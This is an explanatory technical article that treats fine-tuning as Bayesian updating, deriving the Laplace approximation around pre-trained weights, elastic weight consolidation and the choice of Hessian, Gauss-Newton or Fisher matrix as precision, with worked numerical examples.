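# Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating: what a Gaussian fitted around pre-trained weights can and cannot justify

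## What does it mean to treat fine-tuning as a Bayesian update?

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a larger body of data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training searches for values that make the network's predictions good. In a Bayesian account, fine-tuning should treat the first round of training as evidence about the weights, express that evidence as a probability distribution, and update the distribution using the new data. The simplest practical version uses a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, centred on the weights from the first round.

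For language models the first round is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a model with 16 billion weights. Pre-training covered 7.1 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages then improved the model's science and reasoning and lengthened the texts it can handle, and fine-tuning started from the result. The team released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training. For Olmo 3 7B, another open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training and 45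 billion for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, a ratio of about 130 to one.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the checkpoint from pre-training, as a starting point. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, object that this is a very limited way to pass on what a network has learned. If the optimiser finds the best fit to the training data, the end point should depend on the start only where several minima fit equally well. In practice the start matters a good deal, because fine-tuning runs are short and a network's loss has many minima. But then how much of the pre-training survives depends on the step size and the number of steps, and nobody chose those by measuring how firmly the pre-training data determined each weight.

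### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $D$ for a dataset. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over weights before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the data given the weights; for a language model it is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to each token that actually came next. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

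$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all weight settings under the prior. It does not depend on $\theta$, so it only rescales the posterior to make the total probability one. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that it becomes important when comparing whole models.

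Suppose, for simplicity, that a network had only two possible weight settings, $u$ and $v$, each with prior probability 0.5. The data have probability 0.03 under $u$ and 0.02 under $v$. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.015 for $u$ and 0.010 for $v$. Dividing each product by their sum, the marginal likelihood of 0.025, gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 for $u$ and 0.4 for $v$.

Predictions come from the predictive distribution, which averages the answers of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

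$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

If $u$ gives some answer a probability of 0.9 and $v$ gives it 0.2, the prediction is $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2=0.62$. Someone who kept only the more probable setting would report 0.9.

### Weight decay is already a prior

Engineers mostly train networks without mentioning priors. They minimise a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Many add an L2 penalty, a constant times the sum of the squared weights, which they call weight decay because it pulls every weight towards zero.

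This recipe is Bayes' rule in other notation, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, set out. Take the negative logarithm of both sides of the rule:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D)=-\sum_{n}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\;-\;\log p(\theta)\;+\;\log p(D).$$

The sum over examples is the cross-entropy. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $\gamma^2$ for every weight, then $-\log p(\theta)$ equals $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2\gamma^2$ plus a constant, which is the L2 penalty. The last term does not depend on $\theta$. So the weights that minimise the penalised loss also maximise the posterior density, which makes them the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior, and using no penalty corresponds to a flat prior.

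Bayes' rule sums the loss over the $N$ examples, but training code usually averages it. Dividing the whole objective by $N$ doesn't move the minimum, but it changes the coefficient of $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to $1/(N\gamma^2)$. An engineer who keeps the same coefficient as the dataset grows is therefore assuming an increasingly narrow prior.

The main reason to use a Gaussian is that it makes the algebra easy. Arbel and colleagues note that no theoretical evidence favours it over other choices. Centring it at zero is reasonable for a network that starts from scratch, but strange for one already trained on trillions of tokens, because it ignores everything learned about the weights during that training.

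### The old posterior becomes the new prior

Let $A$ be the pre-training data and $B$ the fine-tuning data. Applying Bayes' rule to $B$, with $A$ already in hand, gives

$$p(\theta\mid A,B)=\frac{p(B\mid\theta,A)\,p(\theta\mid A)}{p(B\mid A)} .$$

If $A$ and $B$ are independent given the weights, then $p(B\mid\theta,A)$ is simply $p(B\mid\theta)$, and

$$p(\theta\mid A,B)\;\propto\;p(B\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid A)\;\propto\;p(B\mid\theta)\,p(A\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

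The middle expression is an update in two steps, which uses the posterior after $A$ as the prior for $B$. The expression on the right is training on both datasets at once. The two expressions are the same distribution. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) observes that updating on $B$ first and then $A$ also gives this distribution, because multiplication is commutative. *Variational Continual Learning* (2017) built a training method for neural networks on this recursion.

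In the two-setting example, let $B$ have probability 0.01 under $u$ and 0.04 under $v$. Multiplying these by the posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.006 and 0.016, so $u$ drops to 27 per cent and $v$ rises to 73 per cent. Multiplying the original prior by the likelihoods of both datasets gives 0.00015 and 0.0004, which are in the same ratio, so the final probabilities are the same.

$A$ and $B$ can have a lot in common and still be independent given the weights. The condition requires only that, once $\theta$ is fixed, knowing $A$ gives no further help in predicting $B$, so anything useful in $A$ has to pass through the weights. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, take this as a reason to use networks with plenty of capacity. The condition can fail when the same document appears in both collections, and the update then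 counts that document twice. Tokens within one text also depend on the tokens before them, so *Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (Jing, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which treats fine-tuning a transformer as exactly this kind of update, applies the rule to a whole sequence at a time.

The identity also assumes that the same weights and likelihood suit both datasets. Whether pre-training should still count in full when the task changes is a separate question.

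### One weight, with numbers

With a single weight and Gaussian distributions everywhere, the update has an exact solution, which Kessler and colleagues use as their test case. Let each observation equal the unknown $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. It helps to work with precision, the inverse of the variance: high precision means little uncertainty. Each observation here has precision 1. If the current distribution has mean $m$ and precision $\lambda$, and $n$ new observations arrive with average $\bar y$, then

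$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+n,\qquad m_{\text{new}}=\frac{\lambda m+n\bar y}{\lambda+n}.$$

Precisions add, and the new mean is the average of the old mean and the data, weighted by their precisions.

In this example, the prior has mean 0 and precision 1. Dataset $A$ has nine observations that average 2.0, and dataset $B$ has five that average 3.3. Updating on $A$ gives a precision of $1+9=10$ and a mean of $18/10=1.8$. Then updating on $B$ gives a precision of $10+5=15$ and a mean of $(10\times1.8+5\times3.3)/15=2.3$.

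| Order | After the first dataset | After the second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, then $B$ | mean 1.8, precision 10 | mean 2.3, precision 15 |
| $B$, then $A$ | mean 2.75, precision 6 | mean 2.3, precision 15 |
| Both at once | – | mean 2.3, precision 15 |

Suppose that someone saved the mean of 1.8 after dataset $A$ but discarded the precision. They could no longer compute the correct answer after dataset $B$. Guessing a precision of 1 would give an updated mean of 3.05, while guessing 1,000 would keep it close to 1.8. Plain fine-tuning on $B$ with no penalty, run until it converges, ends at 3.3 regardless of the starting point. This is a small example of the problem that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues complain about.

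If the prior came literally from pre-training and every token carried equal precision, fine-tuning at Olmo's ratio of 130 to one would move the mean less than one per cent of the way towards the new data.

### Curvature and the Hessian

Precision has a geometric meaning. After dataset $A$, the negative log posterior in the example is

$$\tfrac12\cdot10\,(\theta-1.8)^2+\text{constant},$$

a parabola with its lowest point at 1.8. Its second derivative, which measures how sharply it curves, is 10, the same number as the precision. A steep-sided bowl means that the data rule out even small movements of the weight, while a shallow bowl means that they tolerate large ones.

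With many weights the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j},$$

where $L$ is the loss. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for a small movement $\delta$ of the weights the loss rises by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. The entries on the diagonal describe each weight alone, and the others describe how weights interact. Take two weights with

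$$H=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.09. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by the same amount gives a penalty of 0.01, because the changes nearly cancel. If we kept only the diagonal, the penalty would be 0.05 in both cases.

When the posterior is exactly Gaussian, the Hessian of its negative logarithm is the same everywhere and equals the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. For a neural network, the curvature varies with the weights, so a Hessian describes the posterior only near the point where it is computed.

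### What a checkpoint leaves out

The two-step update is exact, so in principle a developer could publish the posterior from pre-training and let anyone else fine-tune as though they had the original data, but nobody can write that posterior down.

In the one-weight example, the number of observations and their average summarised a dataset completely. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle*, use a theorem from the 1930s to explain why this is special. Among models in which the parameter doesn't change the range of possible observations, only the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, the binomial and the Poisson, allows a lossless summary whose size stays fixed as data accumulate. Neural networks are outside this family, so finding the exact posterior density at a new weight setting, even up to the unknown constant, means running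 the network over all 7.1 trillion tokens again. Finding the constant takes even more computation. A grid with only ten values for each of Instella-MoE's 16 billion weights would have $10^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ points to add up.

Using one task's posterior as the prior for the next is hard even in small networks. Kessler and colleagues tested a network with ten hidden units on five simple classification tasks in sequence. After each task, they sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that converges on the true distribution given enough time. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task. The network still lost accuracy on earlier tasks, although it reached perfect test accuracy when trained on all five together. The researchers attributed the failure to the fitted mixture, which had removed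 probability from regions of weight space that the next task needed.

So any workable method has to approximate the posterior. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (Khan, 2025) shows that an update from an approximate posterior does not in general reproduce joint training unless one adds a correction for every past example. Even a single Gaussian is too big to store with its full precision matrix. For 16 billion weights, that matrix has $2.56\times10^{20}$ entries and would take up about a billion terabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with 32 gigabytes for the weights themselves at two bytes each. For Kimi K3, an open model with a reported 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026), the matrix would be about 30,000 times larger.

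Much current work avoids the problem by applying Bayesian methods to only a small part of the network. Jing and colleagues freeze most of the transformer and put a distribution on its final layers. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compares methods that put a distribution on low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices that engineers train while the original weights stay frozen. The adapter methods treat the pre-trained weights as fixed, with no uncertainty about their values.

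A checkpoint is like the 1.8 without the 10, but in many dimensions. It records one point of the posterior, at best the MAP estimate, and no precision in any direction. The Laplace approximation estimates that precision from the curvature of the loss at that point.

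## How does the Laplace approximation turn pre-trained weights into a prior?

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with the Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. It takes the pre-trained weights as the peak, so the only extra work is measuring the curvature there. The method requires no preparation during pre-training, so it works on a downloaded network, as Daxberger and colleagues point out. They also published a software library for it.

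Write $J(\theta)=-\log p(\theta\mid A)$ for the negative log posterior after pre-training on dataset $A$, and $\theta^*$ for the weights in the checkpoint. Apart from a constant, $J$ is the pre-training loss summed over all the examples, plus the weight-decay term. Near $\theta^*$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$J(\theta)\approx J(\theta^*)+g^\top(\theta-\theta^*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

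where $g$ is the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) and $H$ is the Hessian, both at $\theta^*$.

The first term is a constant. The second is zero if $\theta^*$ is a mode, meaning a local maximum of the posterior density, because the gradient $g$ is zero there. The derivation assumes that the checkpoint is a mode. If $g$ were not zero, the quadratic would have its lowest point at $\theta^*-H^{-1}g$ instead of at the checkpoint. Whether the checkpoints of large language models are modes is an empirical question.

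Only the curvature term is left. Changing its sign and exponentiating turns it back into a density:

$$p(\theta\mid A)\approx\frac{(\det H)^{1/2}}{(2\pi)^{D/2}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)\Big),$$

with $D$ the number of weights. This is the formula for a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$, precision matrix $H$ and covariance matrix $H^{-1}$. Its normalising constant comes from a determinant, so there is no grid of weight settings to add up.

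The Laplace approximation can be worked out by hand for a model with a single weight $\theta$ that answers yes with probability $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and no otherwise. Suppose that the ten training examples contain eight yeses and two noes, and that the original prior is flat. The posterior peaks where the model gives yes a probability of 0.8, at $\theta^*=\log 4\approx1.39$. The second derivative of $J$ there is $10\times0.8\times0.2=1.6$, so the approximation is a Gaussian with mean 1.39 and precision 1.6, or a standard deviation of 0.79.

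The exact area under the likelihood curve is 0.0139, and the Laplace formula gives 0.0133. The parabola fits less well away from the peak. Lowering the weight by 1.39 increases the true $J$ by 1.93, and raising it by the same amount increases $J$ by only 1.15, while the parabola gives 1.54 in both directions. With a thousand examples in the same proportions, the precision would be 160 and the standard deviation 0.08, and the lopsidedness would matter much less over so short a range.

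### The precision is roughly N times the Fisher information

$J$ is a sum over examples, so its Hessian is a sum too. If pre-training used $N$ examples and a weight-decay prior with variance $\gamma^2$, then

$$H=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla^2\big[-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta^*)\big]+\frac{1}{\gamma^2}I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Anyone comparing this with *Laplace Redux* will find a minus sign in front of the prior's term there. That must be a misprint, since a Gaussian prior can only add precision.

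Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, replaces the sum with something easier to compute:

$$H\approx N F+\frac{1}{\gamma^2}I .$$

$F$ is the average Fisher information per example. Multiplying the gradient of an answer's log probability by its own transpose gives a matrix, and $F$ is the average of this matrix over answers drawn from the model's own predictions and over examples. In the yes-or-no model, the gradient is 0.2 for a yes and −0.8 for a no. The average square is $0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.64=0.16$, so ten examples give 1.6, which equals the second derivative found above.

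For a deep network, the match is only approximate. Huszár justifies it by assuming that the network predicts its training data almost perfectly, which no language model does, because much of text is unpredictable. Other choices of matrix have different justifications. The Fisher is still practical because it needs only first derivatives, which training code already computes, and it never has negative eigenvalues, so it never implies a negative precision.

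$N$ is very large for a language model. If each token counts as an example, $N$ is 7.1 trillion for Instella-MoE's pre-training. A weight with an average Fisher information of one billionth per token would then have a precision of 7,100, or a standard deviation of 0.012. An original prior with a precision of 1 is negligible by comparison. But for a weight with no Fisher information, the original prior is the only source of precision. The prior also keeps the whole precision matrix invertible, which a Gaussian requires.

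Because $F$ is an average, we can estimate it from a modest sample of the pre-training data and then multiply by $N$, the number of tokens, instead of running the network over all 7.1 trillion tokens again.

### The fine-tuning objective

Now put this Gaussian in place of $p(\theta\mid A)$ in the two-step update, take the negative logarithm and drop the constants. With $M$ fine-tuning examples, the loss to minimise is

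$$-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(y_m\mid x_m,\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Lambda\,(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad \Lambda=NF+\frac{1}{\gamma^2}I .$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second is a quadratic penalty on moving away from the pre-trained weights, which stands in for the whole pre-training dataset. Minimising their sum approximates the MAP estimate that training on both datasets would give.

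Fine-tuning starts at $\theta^*$, where the penalty and its slope are both zero, so the first gradient step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. After that, the penalty pulls the weights back towards $\theta^*$ in proportion to their distance from it, and $\Lambda$ sets the strength of the pull in each direction.

An implementation should omit ordinary weight decay towards zero, because $\theta^*$ and $\Lambda$ already include the original prior and weight decay would count it twice. If the code averages the loss over the $M$ examples, the penalty must also be divided by $M$, so the coefficient of $F$ becomes $N/M$. This is about 130 at Olmo's ratio of pre-training to later training, and would be about 590,000 for a fine-tuning set of ten million tokens.

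The same penalty can apply to low-rank adapters, which change a weight matrix by adding the product of two small matrices to it. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Chen and Garner, 2024) applies the Laplace penalty to this product when adapting language models and speech synthesisers. The adapter still saves memory in training, but some of the changes it can make are now more plausible than others under the prior.

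### From Laplace to elastic weight consolidation

Laplace's method dates from the eighteenth century. Bayesian inference was already practical for linear models, where the posterior can be exactly Gaussian, when David MacKay used the Laplace approximation to extend it to neural networks in 1992 (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*). MacKay called the approach the evidence framework, after the approximate marginal likelihood, which also helps to choose settings such as the width of the prior. In 2004 Eskin, Smola and Vishwanathan published Laplace propagation, which treats each dataset as one factor of the posterior.

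The version that became widely known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. This team, mostly at DeepMind, wanted a network to learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones. They took the idea partly from neuroscience, where experiments on mice suggest that the brain protects the particular synapses that a learned skill depends on. They also had a mathematical reason for optimism. A large network has many weight settings that solve a task equally well, so one that solves the new task probably lies close to the old weights. The EWC loss is

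$$\mathcal L_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2,$$

where $\mathcal L_B$ is the loss on the new task and $F_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the old task's Fisher information.

This is the Laplace objective with only the diagonal of the Fisher, without the original prior, and with an adjustable number $\lambda$ where Bayes' rule puts $N$. In their experiments on Atari games, Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying different values and keeping what worked. That is sensible for an approximation, but a value chosen this way no longer reflects how much data the network saw. Values of $\lambda$ are also not comparable between papers unless the formulas match. Chen and Garner write the penalty without the factor of one half, so $\lambda = 1$ in their formula is equivalent to $\lambda = 2$ in Kirkpatrick's.

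*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that a large proportion of studies of sequential training still use EWC as a baseline. The original EWC paper left the exact implementation unclear and came with no official code, so "EWC" can mean slightly different things in different studies.

### Two weights, one stiff and one loose

Suppose that pre-training ended at the weights $(1, 0)$ with precisions of 500 and 1, and no interaction between them. The fine-tuning loss has its minimum at $(2, 3)$ and a curvature of 10 in each direction. The objective is then

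$$5(\theta_1-2)^2+5(\theta_2-3)^2+250(\theta_1-1)^2+\tfrac12\theta_2^2 .$$

Setting each slope to zero gives the updated weights:

$$\theta_1=\frac{500\times1+10\times2}{510}\approx1.02,\qquad \theta_2=\frac{1\times0+10\times3}{11}\approx2.73 .$$

The precisions add up to 510 and 11.

The first weight barely moves because its old precision is 500, whereas the second weight's is 1. The new loss has the same curvature of 10 for both weights, so the difference comes from the old precision. Each weight moves a fraction $10/(10+\text{old precision})$ of the way to its new optimum, which is 2 per cent for the first and 91 per cent for the second. A precision of 500 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.045, so moving the first weight to 2 would put it 22 standard deviations from its pre-trained value. The second weight had a standard deviation of 1. The pre-training data hardly constrained it,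 so the new data almost entirely determines its value.

The update makes the second weight much harder to move. Another fine-tuning set with the same curvature of 10 would move it a little under half of the way (10/21) towards a new optimum.

### Three or more rounds of training

Training often has more than two rounds. Instella-MoE went through three stages before fine-tuning began, and many developers fine-tune a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions, using either two penalties or a single penalty equal to their sum. Huszár showed that the Laplace approximation gives a different penalty.

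Call the three datasets $A$, $B$ and $C$. After training on $B$ with the penalty from $A$, the weights are at a new minimum, $\theta_B^*$. The consistent procedure is to make a fresh Laplace approximation there. The penalty from $A$ is a quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere and still equals $\Lambda_A$. The loss on $B$ contributes $N_BF_B$. So the objective for $C$ is

$$\mathcal L_C(\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_B^*)^\top\big(\Lambda_A+N_BF_B\big)(\theta-\theta_B^*).$$

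The formula has a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, $\theta_B^*$, and its precision is the running total of the precisions so far. The old centre $\theta_A^*$ no longer appears because it already influenced $\theta_B^*$.

The one-weight Gaussian example makes the difference easy to see. There the mean was 1.8 with precision 10 after $A$, and 2.3 with precision 15 after $B$. Now let $C$ have five observations averaging 4.3. The single penalty gives

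$$\frac{15\times2.3+5\times4.3}{20}=2.8,$$

which is also the answer from pooling all the data. With separate penalties, $A$ has precision 10 around 1.8 and $B$ has precision 5 around 2.3, and the result is

$$\frac{10\times1.8+5\times2.3+5\times4.3}{20}=2.55 .$$

The mistake is to treat 2.3 as the value that dataset $B$ supports, when it is a weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on $A$'s value. As a result, $A$ counts as though it had a precision of 13.3, and $B$ as though it had 1.7. Merging the two penalties first doesn't help, because their sum is centred on 1.97 instead of the correct 2.3.

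In general, then, separate penalties favour earlier tasks. Huszár notes that this bias may never show up in experiments, because tuning $\lambda$ for each task can compensate by giving later tasks more importance.

The single penalty also requires only one set of weights and one total precision, however many rounds of training there have been. It is often called the online version of EWC, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* adopts it.

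Separate penalties can still give the right answer if each has a corrected centre. For $B$, the corrected centre is $(15\times2.3-10\times1.8)/5=3.3$, the average of $B$'s own observations. Separate penalties help a developer who expects to see one of the datasets again, because the developer can drop its penalty and train on the data afresh, much as in Laplace propagation. In a neural network that could be a real improvement, because the running total keeps using the curvature for $A$ measured at $\theta_A^*$ even after the weights have moved.

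None of this affects one round of fine-tuning after one round of pre-training, where Huszár agrees that EWC is a diagonal Laplace approximation with an adjustable $\lambda$.

### From no penalty to full precision

Several familiar ways of fine-tuning are special cases of the same objective, and they differ only in the matrix $\Lambda$.

With $\Lambda=0$ there is no penalty, which is ordinary fine-tuning.

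With $\Lambda=cI$, where $c$ is a single number, the penalty is isotropic, meaning that it depends only on how far the weights move from their pre-trained values and not on the direction. Chen and Garner call this penalty L2-SP, and it is also known as MAP adaptation. It is ordinary weight decay centred on the pre-trained weights instead of zero. It requires no estimate of the Fisher information, so someone with the checkpoint but none of the pre-training data can still use it.

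EWC uses a diagonal $\Lambda$, with a separate penalty strength for each weight. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original, compares EWC with no penalty and with an L2 penalty.

The two-weight example shows the possible gain from each step along this scale. The table gives the updated weights, the rise in the pre-training loss (using its quadratic approximation), and how far the fine-tuning loss stays above its minimum.

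| Penalty | Updated weights | Rise in pre-training loss | Fine-tuning loss above minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 254.5 | 0 | 254.5 |
| Isotropic, $c=51$ | (1.16, 0.49) | 6.8 | 35.0 | 41.8 |
| Diagonal, (500, 1) | (1.02, 2.73) | 3.8 | 5.2 | 9.0 |

A value of 51 gives about the smallest sum that an isotropic penalty can achieve here. A lower value would let the first weight drift, greatly increasing the pre-training loss. A higher one would restrict the second weight even more, although pre-training gives almost no reason to restrict it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues similarly object that giving every weight an equal coefficient protects the old task but prevents the model from learning the new one.

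In this example the diagonal is also the full precision matrix, because the two weights don't interact. To see what a diagonal penalty can miss, take pre-trained weights of $(0, 0)$ and the matrix from the earlier Hessian example,

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

under which raising both weights together is expensive and moving them in opposite directions is cheap. Let the fine-tuning loss have a curvature of 1 in each direction. If its optimum is at $(1,-1)$, the full matrix moves the weights halfway there, to $(0.5,-0.5)$. If its optimum is at $(1,1)$, the full matrix moves them only a tenth of the way, to $(0.1,0.1)$. Keeping just the diagonal gives a move of one-sixth in both cases. So a diagonal penalty can be too strict in one direction and too lax in another at the same time, and no choice of $\lambda$ will fix both.

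Freezing a weight is equivalent to giving it a prior with infinite precision. An engineer who freezes the early layers and trains the last few without a penalty therefore assigns infinite precision to the early layers and zero precision to the last few. In this view, freezing makes a strong claim about the pre-training posterior, and engineers usually do it without measuring any curvature.

Chen and Garner also use a Kronecker-factored penalty, a compromise between the diagonal and the full matrix. It builds an approximate matrix for each layer from two much smaller ones. This keeps interactions between weights in the same layer but ignores those between layers.

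## Which matrix should serve as the precision: the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix or the Fisher information?

For a language model, the best-supported choice is the Fisher information, computed with next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Strictly, the Laplace approximation uses the Hessian, but away from an exact minimum the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which a Gaussian's precision matrix cannot have. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that can produce negative eigenvalues, and for the usual losses it equals the Fisher information. Much published code instead computes the empirical Fisher, which is a different matrix despite its similar name.

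### Splitting the Hessian in two

The network turns weights into outputs, and the loss function turns those outputs into a single number. In a language model, the outputs are logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities, counts here as part of the loss function.

For example $n$, let $J_n$ be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, $S_n$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_{nk}$ the slope of the loss in output $k$. The chain rule splits the Hessian of the average loss into

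$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top S_n J_n}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n\sum_k r_{nk}\,\nabla^2 f_k(x_n,\theta)}_{R}.$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that it is also the Hessian you get by replacing the network with a linear approximation to its outputs around the current weights. $R$ contains the network's own curvature, multiplied by the residuals $r_{nk}$. With cross-entropy, the residual for the token that came next is its predicted probability minus one, and the residual for every other token is its predicted probability.

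A tiny network is enough to see both parts. It has two layers with one weight each, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input by both. For an input of 1 the output is $ab$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-y)^2$ for a target $y$. At $a=b=1$ with a target of 0.5, the residual is 0.5 and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

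The Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are 2.5 for moving both weights together and −0.5 for moving them in opposite directions. The Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0 for the same directions. With a target of 1.5, the residual becomes −0.5 and the Hessian's eigenvalues become 1.5 and 0.5, while the Gauss-Newton matrix stays the same. So dropping $R$ can make the curvature look too high or too low.

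$R$ is zero if the network is linear in its weights, because $\nabla^2 f$ is then zero. It is also zero if every residual is zero, which is nearly the case under Huszár's assumption of near-perfect prediction. But the residuals only have to cancel, a weaker condition that suits language models better. In the yes-or-no model with eight yeses and two noes, each yes has a residual of −0.2 and each no has a residual of 0.8. They sum to zero, even though the model isn't certain of any answer. In general, $R$ averages to zero if, for each input, the answers occur in the proportions that the network predicts. Cross-entropy training rewards accurate probabilities, so a pre-trained language model may come close to this on its own training text even if it can't predict most tokens with confidence.

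ReLU activations output either zero or their input unchanged, so they have no curvature of their own. In networks that use them, $H$ and $G$ agree within each layer but can differ in the entries that pair weights from different layers, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) explains. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* also states that the two matrices coincide in these networks, which is too strong. The tiny network has no activation function, and its $R$ is still non-zero in the entries that pair $a$ with $b$. In a transformer, even the agreement within layers is only approximate, because attention puts a softmax in the middle of the network.

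### Why a Gaussian needs positive eigenvalues

A Gaussian with precision $\Lambda$ has a density proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\delta^\top\Lambda\delta)$ at a displacement $\delta$ from its centre. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the exponent is positive, so the density grows without limit and can't integrate to one. With the eigenvalue of −0.5 above, the density ten units from the centre along that direction would be about 72 billion times higher than at the centre.

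The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, so $S_n$ has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does any example's contribution $J_n^\top S_nJ_n$. The matrix can still have zero eigenvalues, as in the tiny network, and in the corresponding directions all the precision comes from the original prior.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* gives other reasons to prefer $G$. Contributions to $G$ from different examples cannot cancel, so a small sample of data estimates it more reliably than $H$. The sign of each contribution to $R$ depends on the residuals and on the local curvature of individual units, and either can change sign after a modest change in the weights. Contributions to $G$ take their sign from the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, which keeps its sign everywhere. These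 arguments come from work on optimisers, which recompute the matrix during training. A prior keeps one matrix for the whole of fine-tuning, so it should matter even more that the matrix stays reliable as the weights move. But these arguments don't prove that $G$ gives a more accurate posterior than a Hessian that happens to be positive definite.

### When Gauss-Newton equals Fisher

Write $g=\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for the gradient of an answer's log probability. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) gives two equivalent forms of the Fisher information:

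$$F=\mathbb E\big[g\,g^\top\big]=-\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\big],$$

where the answers $y$ come from the model's own predictions. The expression on the right is an average of the same second derivatives that make up the Hessian, but over the model's answers instead of the real ones. For answers drawn from the model, the residuals cancel exactly, so $R$ disappears and only the average of $J^\top SJ$ is left.

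If $S$ does not depend on the answer, that average is the Gauss-Newton matrix, so $F=G$. This holds for softmax with cross-entropy, where $S=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ depends on the list of predicted probabilities $p$ but not on the correct token. It also holds for squared error with a fixed variance, and more generally when the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential-family distribution.

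It fails for some other models. Suppose that a network predicts both the mean and the log variance of a Gaussian, outputs zero for each, and then meets an observation of 2. The second derivatives of the loss are

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is −2, so one eigenvalue is negative and the Gauss-Newton construction no longer guarantees a valid matrix. The Fisher information does.

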